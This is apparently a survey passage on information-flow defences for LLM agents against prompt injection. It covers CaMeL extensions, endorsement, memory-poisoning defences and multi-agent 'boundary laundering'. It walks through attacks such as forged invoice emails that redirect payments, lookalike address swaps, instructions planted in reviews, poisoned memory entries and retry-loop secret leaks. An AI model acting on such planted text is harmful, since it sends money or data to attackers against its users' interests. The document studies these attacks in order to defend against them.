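CaMeL's planner writes the whole program first, so another program can examine it before the assistant opens any email. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this with model checking, which explores every path a system could take and tests each one against a rule.

CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. It labels the states with the tools called and the origins of their arguments. When the program branches, the checker follows both branches, and at a loop it considers both repeating and exiting. It treats anything from an untrusted source or from the quarantined model as tainted. If it can't determine in advance whether a value will be trusted, it assumes the value is tainted.

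The company writes its rules in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan calls send_money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. It would reject the invoice program, because the amount comes from the email. The company would have to drop the condition on the amount, leaving

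AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬recipient_tainted)

The invoice program would then pass, as long as the company had marked the supplier directory as a trusted source. A program that took the account number from the email would fail.

When a plan fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a path through the program that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT turns this into a plain-language explanation and asks the planner for a new plan, up to a set number of attempts. No tool has run yet, so the explanation contains nothing from the email, and the planner can revise the plan without seeing planted text. The check also avoids half-finished tasks, whereas CaMeL alone might carry out several steps and then block the last one.

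CaMeL's ordinary policies check one call at a time, while CaMeLoT can also check the order of calls and whether a required step ever happens. The company could require every plan to look up the supplier before paying, or require that every query a plan opens with the finance team eventually gets an answer. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven such rules on plans for an agent that investigates security alerts. One rule required the agent to confirm which computer was affected before disconnecting it from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately faulty plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how common such faults are.

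CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. Most of the rest depend on facts available only while the plan is running, such as who can currently read a shared file, so the system keeps CaMeL's checks during the run. The researchers compared the two on AgentDojo, setting aside 22 tasks in which the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The two systems agreed on whether to allow 59 of the other 75 plans.

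A plan can also satisfy every security rule without doing what the user asked. To catch such plans, CaMeLoT can use a language model to extract requirements from the user's request, such as "a payment must be possible", which ordinary code then translates into temporal logic. The model identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Its mistakes on the other 12 could lead CaMeLoT to reject a good plan or approve an incomplete one.

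The checker ignores the conditions that determine which branch runs, so it can be too strict or too lenient. It would reject a program that pays the account number in the email only if that number matches the directory. The program is safe, but the number still comes from the email. The planner can easily fix this by using the directory's copy of the number. The opposite error is harder to fix. If a program pays the directory's account only when the bill is due according to the email, it satisfies the rule because the recipient is untainted, even though the email determines whether the company pays.

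## When the data has to decide the write

CaMeL and FIDES can pay the printing invoice because the email supplies only an amount, which the planner can pass along without reading it. But if a user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do list, the planner can't choose its tools in advance, because they depend on whether the list contains a payment, a message or a meeting.

Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent. Write S(d) for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state d. A task is data-independent if one sequence works for every state the agent might encounter:

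⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, over all possible d

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works for every state. Paying a fixed rent to a known account, for example, is data-independent. Costa and colleagues classify 5.0% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data-dependent, along with 10.0% of travel tasks, 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. Of the 97 tasks, 20 are data-dependent, and 16 of those are in banking and Slack, where plain label tracking also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

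An agent under strict separation can't reliably complete a task if untrusted data determines the correct write. Suppose two states differ only in what an outsider wrote, and each requires a different write. Noninterference requires the agent to make the same trusted writes in both states, so it must get at least one wrong, however capable the model is. The agent can still complete the tasks on a to-do list that only the user can edit, because the planner may read that list.

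### Letting a value through

To complete the remaining tasks, a system has to make exceptions through endorsement, which is a deliberate, checked decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for a stated use. If the check is careless, an attacker can exploit the exception.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, require endorsement to be robust, a principle from earlier research on information flow. The untrusted value can make the check fail, but it must not influence the check or the expected answer. In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Asking a second language model whether the name is right would not be robust, because an attacker could choose a name containing text that argues for its approval. In a robust check, a component that never receives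 the forum's name works out the expected name from trusted sources, and ordinary code then compares the two names.

The same test applies to the invoice. Asking a second model whether the account number in the email looks genuine is not robust, because the forger wrote the email. Comparing the number with the supplier directory is robust as long as the forger can't edit the directory. The forger can still cause a mismatch and delay a payment, but can't get an account of their choice accepted.

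### How much a typed answer can carry

A weaker safeguard limits the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as a date or a yes/no value. If the type has n possible values, an attacker can pass at most log₂ n bits through the answer.

| Answer | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of four categories | 4 | 2 |
| An amount in pence, up to 1,500 pounds | 150,000 | 17.2 |
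| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |

The information in repeated answers adds up. If each of k answers has n choices, there are nᵏ combinations, which carry k × log₂ n bits. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers have about 134 million combinations, enough to encode any eight-digit account number. A program that limits the information in each answer therefore also has to limit the total.

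Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL that exposes secrets. CaMeL tracks labels inside an ordinary retry loop but doesn't track the loop itself. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries can extract the whole secret.

A bit count limits an attacker's choices but not the harm a choice can do. Suppose the planner's program checks whether the supplier has changed banks and pays the account on the invoice if the answer is yes. A false "yes" is only one bit, but it can send the money to a forger. An inflated amount carries 17.2 bits, but it does limited damage if the payment can go only to the real supplier. Seip and colleagues likewise argue that a single bit can steer an agent into a harmful branch.

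Limiting answers to a small set suits jobs such as sorting email. FIDES has an option to do this, though its evaluation didn't use it. Garby and colleagues show how a program could enforce such a limit. The program endorses a copy of the answer, compares that copy with a fixed list and releases it only if it is on the list. It must endorse the copy before comparing it, because a test on the untrusted original would make the whole branch untrusted, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. They haven't yet formally proved the bit limit for this construction. The method wouldn't help with the invoice, since account numbers and amounts don't come from short lists.

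### Matching a trusted record

Checking the account number against the supplier directory is the better option, because the attacker can then influence only whether the payment goes ahead. The directory doesn't list this month's amount, but a company that records purchase orders could check the amount against them.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language with rules for such lookups. The developer names a slot and specifies in advance which tool, arguments and field of the result may fill it. Adapted to the invoice, the policy might include:

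```
resolve payee: lookup_supplier(name: "printing supplier") -> account
payment.send(@payee) { quota: 1 where: {amount: range(0, 1500)} }
```

The slot is empty until the assistant makes that exact lookup, and no payment can go out before then. An email labeled as coming from the directory can't fill the slot. When the assistant proposes a payment, the program compares the proposed account with the one in the slot. The program doesn't check where the assistant got the number, so a number copied from the invoice passes if it matches.

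If the assistant repeats the lookup and gets the same account, the slot stays valid. If the result differs or is malformed, the slot becomes unusable for the rest of the task. This check catches a directory entry that someone changes between the two lookups, but not one that someone forged before the first. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can return a wrong address, which their program would then enforce correctly.

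The quota limits the number of payments. The program counts each call against the quota before running the tool, and a failed call still counts because it may have moved money. Every action also needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application.

Quotas make later policy changes risky. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. A developer then extends the first permission to cover either file. The program uses the first permission that matches, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can now delete A twice, but it can no longer delete A and then B. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test a checker for this problem. It approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved revision can still be unsafe.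 Raising the payment quota from one to two, for example, would preserve every old workflow but allow a second payment.

The tests with live agents are less informative. In one set of attacks, an unguarded Qwen agent sent out a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes agent in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, but so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand for the task. Under attack, the two agents completed only 5 and 10 of their 20 tasks, with or without a guard. None of the attacks on three Claude configurations succeeded, so those trials show no security benefit.

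### Confirmation and delegation

If there is no trusted record to match, the user can confirm the value. As with a staged payment, the confirmation should cover only the exact request. In Agenra, for example, each approval covers one tool, its exact arguments and the stored values they came from, and it expires after one attempt. If the agent recomputes a document, it needs a new approval even if the text is identical. An approval doesn't remove other restrictions, so a user can't release a confidential report by approving the email that contains it.

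To avoid frequent approval requests, a user can instead delegate the choice when giving the task. For example, the request "pay the bill named in this file" lets the file determine the account and amount. Garby and colleagues consider this a legitimate reason for endorsement, provided the system records the decision before it opens the file. The account number can then carry all 26.6 bits. The user has authorised the file as a source but hasn't checked that its contents are genuine.

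### Checking values on a screen

The problem is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a single screenshot can contain a bank's buttons, a stranger's message and an advertisement. Seip and colleagues' agent, SA-CUA, first hides the entire screen from its planner, then reveals regions that only the website's operator can change. It identifies these regions by applying stored rules to the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers also use.

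The researchers compared these rules with 160 screens they had labelled by hand. The rules hid all free text from outsiders, but also hid 61.8% or 76.8% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. An optional shortcut also reveals values such as prices and dates, which are too short to contain an instruction. A price can still be false, so the planner could treat a forged amount as trusted.

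A quarantined model reads the hidden regions and returns typed values, which the planner receives only as names. The planner has to endorse a value before it can read it or use it in a consequential action. Several checks are available:

- The planner can compare a value with the user's request, or with what the model already knew before the task began.
- It can look for a package in a curated registry or a file in an approved listing.
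- It can derive the answer again from an approved website.
- For a shell command, a parser splits the command into its parts and checks each one. It refuses anything it can't analyse.

Before the agent starts, a classifier also sends back requests that are too vague for these checks. A user can ask for "the package that prints coloured text", but can't tell the agent to follow whatever instructions are on the screen. "Pay the bill named in this file" might also be too vague, because it doesn't describe the account or the amount in a way the agent could verify.

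Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA with two planner models on 185 attack tasks. In 78 of them, the attacker replaced a value with another of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. These swaps succeeded against an unprotected agent in 43.6% of those tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna. No attack of any kind succeeded against SA-CUA or against CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed, first with Qwen and then with GPT.

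| Tasks | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack unrelated to the task (42) | 81.7%; 97.6% | 61.1%; 73.8% | 88.9%; 100.0% |
| Attack posing as a step of the task (65) | 95.4%; 98.5% | 18.5%; 27.7% | 86.2%; 81.5% |
| Attack replacing a value (78) | 53.4%; 60.3% | 18.8%; 29.5% | 50.9%; 69.2% |
| No attack, OSWorld (36) | 58.3%; 58.3% | 8.3%; 8.3% | 30.6%; 38.9% |
| No attack, UCM-B (99) | 90.9%; 91.9% | 9.1%; 19.2% | 50.5%; 49.5% |

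The last two rows better show how much SA-CUA reduces task completion, because the researchers built its checks around the kinds of values in their attack tasks. On the other two benchmarks, SA-CUA completed only about half to two thirds as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks depend on information with no independent source. If a user wants to buy a laptop with a particular feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that the laptop has it. Even with caching, SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens per successful run as the unprotected agent.

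The zero attack rate depends on what the system trusts. Anyone can publish on GitHub, but Seip and colleagues treat it as a reference for checking software because the agent couldn't complete many of the tasks otherwise. They don't claim to protect private data.

Value swaps can still fool recent models. In a small test of ten hard cases with Anthropic's standard safeguards, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice. Both times it sent a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a colleague's, an error similar to paying a forged invoice.

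### Fixing the use of a value in advance

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, restrict where an untrusted value may go, without checking whether it is correct. Before each action, the planner writes a short program based only on the trusted parts of the screen. The program specifies what to ask about the untrusted parts and how to use the answers. In their notation, slightly simplified, the next action is

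action = f_act(trusted screen, f_end(untrusted screen))

The function f_end extracts the permitted values, and f_act determines what those values may influence. The planner fixes both functions before any untrusted content can affect them. Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement.

In one example, a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The review contains an instruction to paste it into the title field instead. The program lets the agent use the review only as text for the description field, so the agent copies the instruction along with the rest and leaves the title alone. A separate step finds the field on a screen with the untrusted regions hidden, because a misleading advertisement could otherwise make the agent click in the wrong place.

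Secure-CUA's planner writes a new program for each action, so it can adapt as the screen changes, while CaMeL-CUA has to plan the whole task in advance. In 6,000 runs on 400 web tasks with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA.

Those runs contained no attacks. The security claim rests on a proof, which assumes that the trusted parts of the screen are already identified for the system. Secure-CUA's small loss of utility also reflects a weaker requirement than SA-CUA's, though the two groups used different benchmarks. If a program lets an email supply the account number for a payment, Secure-CUA will enter the number from a forged email in the correct field.

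### Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit instruction in LLMbda, the small programming language for which they proved noninterference. A program can send prompts to a model and work on a temporary copy of the conversation. To quarantine an email, the program clears the copy, puts the email in it and takes back only the model's answer. Every value carries a label, including values from code the model wrote.

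Their theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in untrusted data. Each trusted outcome must be equally likely in both, except for differences that could come from runs that produce no result, perhaps because a check stopped them. If u and v are the chances that each run produces no result, the statistical distance between their trusted outcomes is at most

(u + v) / 2

The statistical distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all the outcomes. If 2% of runs with a genuine email and 6% of runs with a forged one produce no result, the distance is at most 4 percentage points. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a payment but can't steer it through values that the program treats as trusted. The theorem covers every program without endorsements, even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. It depends on the developer labelling the data sources correctly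 and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

The instruction "endorse" takes a target label and a value, and returns the value with its integrity raised to that label. It doesn't affect secrecy, so endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. A second theorem guarantees that no endorsement can cause a leak of secrets, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies.

An endorsement also can't raise a value above the integrity of the code that performs the endorsement. If an attacker gets the model to generate code from a forged email, that code is untrusted and any endorsement in it has no effect. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the email by mistake. Garby and colleagues therefore describe an optional version that marks endorsed values and refuses to endorse anything derived from them.

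None of this protects an account number that the program has deliberately endorsed. The endorsement exists to let the outside value influence the payment, so the theorem can't rule out a forged number. A reviewer can at least find each such exception in the program's code.

### What the banking results show

The researchers tested the language with an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The planner first practises on invented data, with tools that don't change anything, so it can correct its errors without reading a real file. It then writes the final program and decides what to endorse. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over three runs.

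| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

Randori, with its label checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved its utility. The 37.5% is 6 of 16 tasks, the same result Nikolaou and colleagues found with a different model.

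With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so "about as many" is only a rough comparison. Endorsement explains only part of Randori's lead over CaMeL when CaMeL's checks are on. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori led by 27.1 points but dropped only 10.4 points when endorsement was removed. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that Randori's policies are less strict than CaMeL's, which probably explains some of the remaining lead.

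Randori resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered nine attacks on each task, repeated three times with three models. About two thirds of the runs were easy to defend because the attack needed a tool call or file read that the user's task didn't involve. Only 423 runs used attacks that the planned program could have carried out. Even these attacks rarely tested the labels, since CaMeL without policy checks resisted them in 138 of 141 runs with MiMo-v2.5 and in all 141 with GPT-5.2. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the labels than the attack results are.

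### The tasks no label can settle

Both failures came from the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori endorsed the details and paid. With endorsement turned off, the label checks blocked the attack, but they would also block payment of a genuine bill.

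Garby and colleagues argue that CaMeL, FIDES, TACIT and their own system fail on the same few cases because those cases lie beyond any information-flow defence. But the failures they report are of two kinds, and neither occurred in all four systems. Their system and CaMeL both failed on the bill in a file. CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT failed on the quoted hotel review, which AgentDojo's scoring counted as an attack. Some overlap is also unsurprising because the systems ran on the same benchmark.

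The claim is better supported by reasoning about the bill itself, which requires no experiment. A genuine file and a forged one carry the same label, and the user's request covers both. A rule based only on the labels and the request must treat them alike, so it either allows payment to the forger or blocks payment to the real supplier. The same reasoning applies to any file an outsider could have altered.

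A program can still tell the two bills apart if the supplier is in the directory. It can check the account number on each bill against the directory, which contains information that the labels don't. If the supplier isn't in the directory, the company has to choose which error to accept. SA-CUA would ask for a more specific request, CaMeL's policies would block the payment, and Randori would pay because the user had delegated the choice to the file. Delegation may be reasonable for a small bill in a folder that only colleagues can edit, but it is a poor basis for paying an invoice that anyone could have emailed.

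## Writes that are read again later

Checking an invoice against the supplier directory works only if outsiders can't influence the directory, but the assistant has a tool for editing it. Suppose a forger poses as the printing supplier and emails the company a new bank account number. The assistant saves the number with update_supplier_record, which looks like routine office work. A month later, in a new conversation, the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier 1,240 pounds, and lookup_supplier returns the forger's account as directory data.

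Several earlier defences would now help the forger because they rely on the account in the directory: the payment handle for one supplier, the staged payment that names only the supplier, and the comparison with a trusted record. A filter would also find no planted text, because the second conversation doesn't contain the email.

### The label a month later

The tracking loop would block the directory edit if the company counted it as consequential. A company might not, because the edit moves no money. The formal model of Costa and colleagues covers this case because it labels stored data as well as messages. Write τ(x) for the label on a stored item x, R(f) for the items that tool f may read, and W(f) for the items it may write. After a call with label ℓ_f on the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ on its arguments, the program computes

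ℓ = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ (the join of τ(x) for every x in R(f))

It then puts ℓ on the tool's result and on every item in W(f). The table shows the account number through both months, where T means trusted and U means untrusted.

| Event | If the directory stores labels | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the forged email | History becomes U | History becomes U |
| It calls update_supplier_record | Record becomes U | Record changes and the label is lost |
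| A month later, the user asks for a payment | New history is T | New history is T |
| The assistant calls lookup_supplier | Result is U | Result is T, the default for directory data |
| It calls send_money | Blocked | Allowed, and the forger receives the money |

The rule relabels every record the tool can write to, even if the tool changes only one. The email could have determined which of the 40 suppliers' records changed, so the 39 unchanged records depend on the email too. With a general editing tool, one untrusted email would make the whole directory untrusted. A tool that can edit only the printing company's record would limit the label to that record.

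The developer also has to include in R(f) any record that the tool may leave unchanged, because its old value carries over. Otherwise, a trusted edit to one supplier's record would mark all forty records as trusted, including the forged one. To make the forged record trusted again, an employee could phone the supplier and enter the confirmed number with a tool that always overwrites exactly that record.

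### Databases and files without labels

In FIDES, tools return labels in a metadata field alongside each part of a result, so the tool needs a source for them. An ordinary supplier database has columns for names and account numbers but none for who influenced those values. A text file has no standard place for such a label, and an outside accounting service may not let the company add one. The label also has to survive every export and copy. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists persistence across sessions as a requirement for labels on sensitive data.

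If a store can't keep labels, the simplest fallback is to treat everything in it as untrusted. This suits a shared mailbox or a public wiki. But if the company treated the supplier directory this way, the assistant couldn't rely on it for any payment, and the user would have to confirm every account.

The company could instead keep the labels in a separate table, where a gateway in front of the database would record the label of the last write to each field. The table becomes wrong when someone changes the database without going through the gateway, such as with a bulk import. To detect this, the gateway could store a fingerprint of each value with its label. It would then treat any value that no longer matches its fingerprint as untrusted.

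*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that keeps private data in a separate labelled store. Each item's name also serves as its label, and GAAP adds an item only after the user confirms it. This prevents the agent from storing a social security number as a date of birth and then applying the wrong permission. Users have to keep private data out of their requests, because GAAP can't apply the right labels to it there.

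The company could also refuse untrusted writes to any store it treats as trusted, so that store would need no labels. This is probably the best choice for the supplier directory, because suppliers rarely change banks. The assistant could put proposed changes in a separate list for an employee to check by phone. Refusing untrusted writes would be a poor choice for customer case notes, which agents may update all day from outsiders' messages.

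### Agent memory

Many agents save notes about users' preferences, past decisions and documents, and retrieve them in later conversations. This is the most common way that agents reread what they wrote, because they often save notes without being specifically asked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that current defences typically check entries when the agent writes them but don't reassess them later. It also warns that models can lose labels when they paraphrase and combine their inputs.

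Checking who wrote an entry doesn't show where its contents came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants text in several sources and waits for the agent to summarise them. The agent then saves the summary as its own note. A digital signature would correctly confirm that the agent wrote the note, but it wouldn't show that the contents came from the attacker.

MemLineage records which earlier entries influenced each new one and estimates the strength of each link. An entry becomes untrusted if every link between it and an outside source is above a threshold, and the program then refuses sensitive calls that rely on the entry. In one test, the estimated strength fell with each rewrite, so that link k had a weight of

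0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the label through four rewrites and lose it at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length, but a lower threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted. The formal rule of Costa and colleagues keeps the label through any number of rewrites, because repeated joins never weaken it.

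In scripted tests without a live model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. The tests confirm that the rules work if the estimates are good, but they did not check whether a model would produce such estimates.

### How PerMIT handles remembered data

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memories from the planner instead of estimating their influence. A quarantined model searches the memory, and the planner receives only a handle, a name that stands for the hidden entry. An empty search also returns a handle, so the planner can't tell whether anything matched.

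Only what the user types, or later confirms, counts as trusted. Tool results, pasted text and the quarantined model's summaries are all untrusted. PerMIT then applies different rules before and after endorsement:

- If nobody has endorsed a value, it can't enter any tool call, even a web search, until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewer sees the exact value, its source, the tool and the user's original instruction.
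- Acceptance creates a new, trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. The planner can read the copy and reuse it with the same tool without asking again.
- Using the copy with a different sensitive tool requires another confirmation. By default, using it with a tool that the company hasn't classed as sensitive doesn't.

If the assistant had saved the forger's account number in memory, the reviewer would have to accept the number before the assistant could make the first payment. But if the reviewer accepted it by mistake, the assistant could use it in later payments without a new check. PerMIT also doesn't tie an approval to a purpose or to the other arguments of the call, so an account approved for the printing company could end up in the same payment as an amount approved for another supplier. Agenra's approvals, which cover one exact call and expire after one attempt, are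 safer for payments but require more confirmations.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about PerMIT. One of them, Action Integrity, guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value the user accepted for that tool. It assumes that the user meant to accept each value.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same user input, starting conditions and random choices, but different untrusted data. Let D be the complete record of what PerMIT displayed for review and what the reviewer decided, and let B be the planner's behaviour, including its tool calls and replies. Then

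if D(run 1) = D(run 2), then B(run 1) = B(run 2)

The forged email can therefore influence the planner only by changing what the reviewer sees or decides. This restriction is a form of noninterference that allows endorsement.

Jiang and colleagues checked both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check covers runs of any length for a single user, but not memory shared between users or the full handling of batches of calls. It also can't establish that the installed software matches the model or that a reviewer decided correctly. The proof files are available only on request until the paper is published.

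They also measured memory poisoning with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in one session to take effect in a later one. The table shows the attack success rate for four ways of storing memories without a defence, and then for two versions of PerMIT.

| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit memory | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
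| Mem0, a memory program | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Search over stored text | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Sliding window of past text | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, accepting every request | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, with the model as reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The type of memory mattered as much as the model, since the rate for Kimi K2.5 ranged from 0% to 80% across memory types. PerMIT's rates were low even when it accepted every request, so hiding the memories may account for more of the improvement than the review does. The comparison is imperfect because the PerMIT tests combined ordinary runs with specially designed probes.

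All the published rates are multiples of 5%, so each setting may have been tested with as few as 20 attacks. With 20 attacks, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as 0% about one time in eight. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who search for text that deceives the reviewing model.

PerMIT can pool approvals so that users don't each have to check the same shared entry. In one test with up to 90 agents, an entry needed ten approvals before others could use it without review, and a rejection could send it to a larger panel. None of the 12 planted entries passed. But the risk was higher in simulations where reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. For example, ten employees who had all received the forger's announcement might well approve the same false account.

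### Handoffs between agents

A company could try to restore the separation by splitting the assistant into one agent that reads email but has no write tools and another that can make payments but never opens email. The reading agent then reports that the printing supplier has a new account and asks for a payment of 1,240 pounds. The payment agent treats this report as a request from its user, so the forger's account number still reaches send_money.

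Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. It caused the leak of job applicants' data in their three-agent CaMeL system. They also prove that it can happen in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents are arranged in a tree where each takes requests from one parent. In every such system, some user request will make an agent's plan depend on the untrusted data, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that agents can freely pass the result of one call into another.

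Their solution of sending instructions and data separately is called multi-CaMeL. Its interpreter keeps tool results out of the message that the receiving planner reads. For the invoice, the request might be:

```
payment_agent(
    message="Pay the printing supplier the amount provided.",
    variables={"amount": invoice.amount,
               "account": invoice.account})
```

The variables keep their provenance tags, so the payment agent could apply a policy that accepts the amount from the email but rejects the account.

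Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on five models, with 949 attack cases for each. Without CaMeL, most successful attacks were against older models. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The few attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them.

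Separating instructions from data reduced task completion much less than CaMeL itself did. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some failures occurred when an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The parent's program continued because its planner couldn't detect the substitution. The same kind of failure could lead a payment agent to pay last month's invoice.

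Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's failure to track influence from skipped branches, so the current software may not always keep untrusted data out of the message. The design also doesn't cover agents that communicate through shared memory. If the reading agent could edit the supplier directory, it could pass the forger's account to the payment agent without sending a message.

### Permissions spread over several agents

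Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such routes before the agents run. The analysis starts from a list of each agent's permissions. Two agents "meet" if one can write something the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. The analysis then measures how far apart their resources are in a tree of the company's departments. If D is the depth of the smallest department that contains two different resources, the distance is

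distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D+1)

The sensitivity factor ranges from 1 to 2. For each pair of agents that share a resource, the analysis takes the greatest distance between anything one may write and anything the other may read. If that distance reaches a threshold, the analysis links the two agents. It then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach through these links.

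Parisel applies this to ten invented agents. The analysis flags two pairs even though each agent stays within its individual limit. In one pair, an agent that requests a software release also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. In the other, an assistant can influence payment checks in the same way because it edits the directory that another agent checks payments against.

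But the analysis could miss the invoice problem. In Parisel's example, the threshold is 0.21875, and two resources in the finance department are at most 2 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.0625 apart. If both agents worked only with finance data, the analysis would not link them. A threshold of zero would include the link, but the company would then have to review every pair of agents that share a record or can communicate.

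Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company, and a link shows only that one agent could influence another. The method can still help a company find the shared stores that need labels or write restrictions, including stores it would miss by checking each agent's permissions separately.
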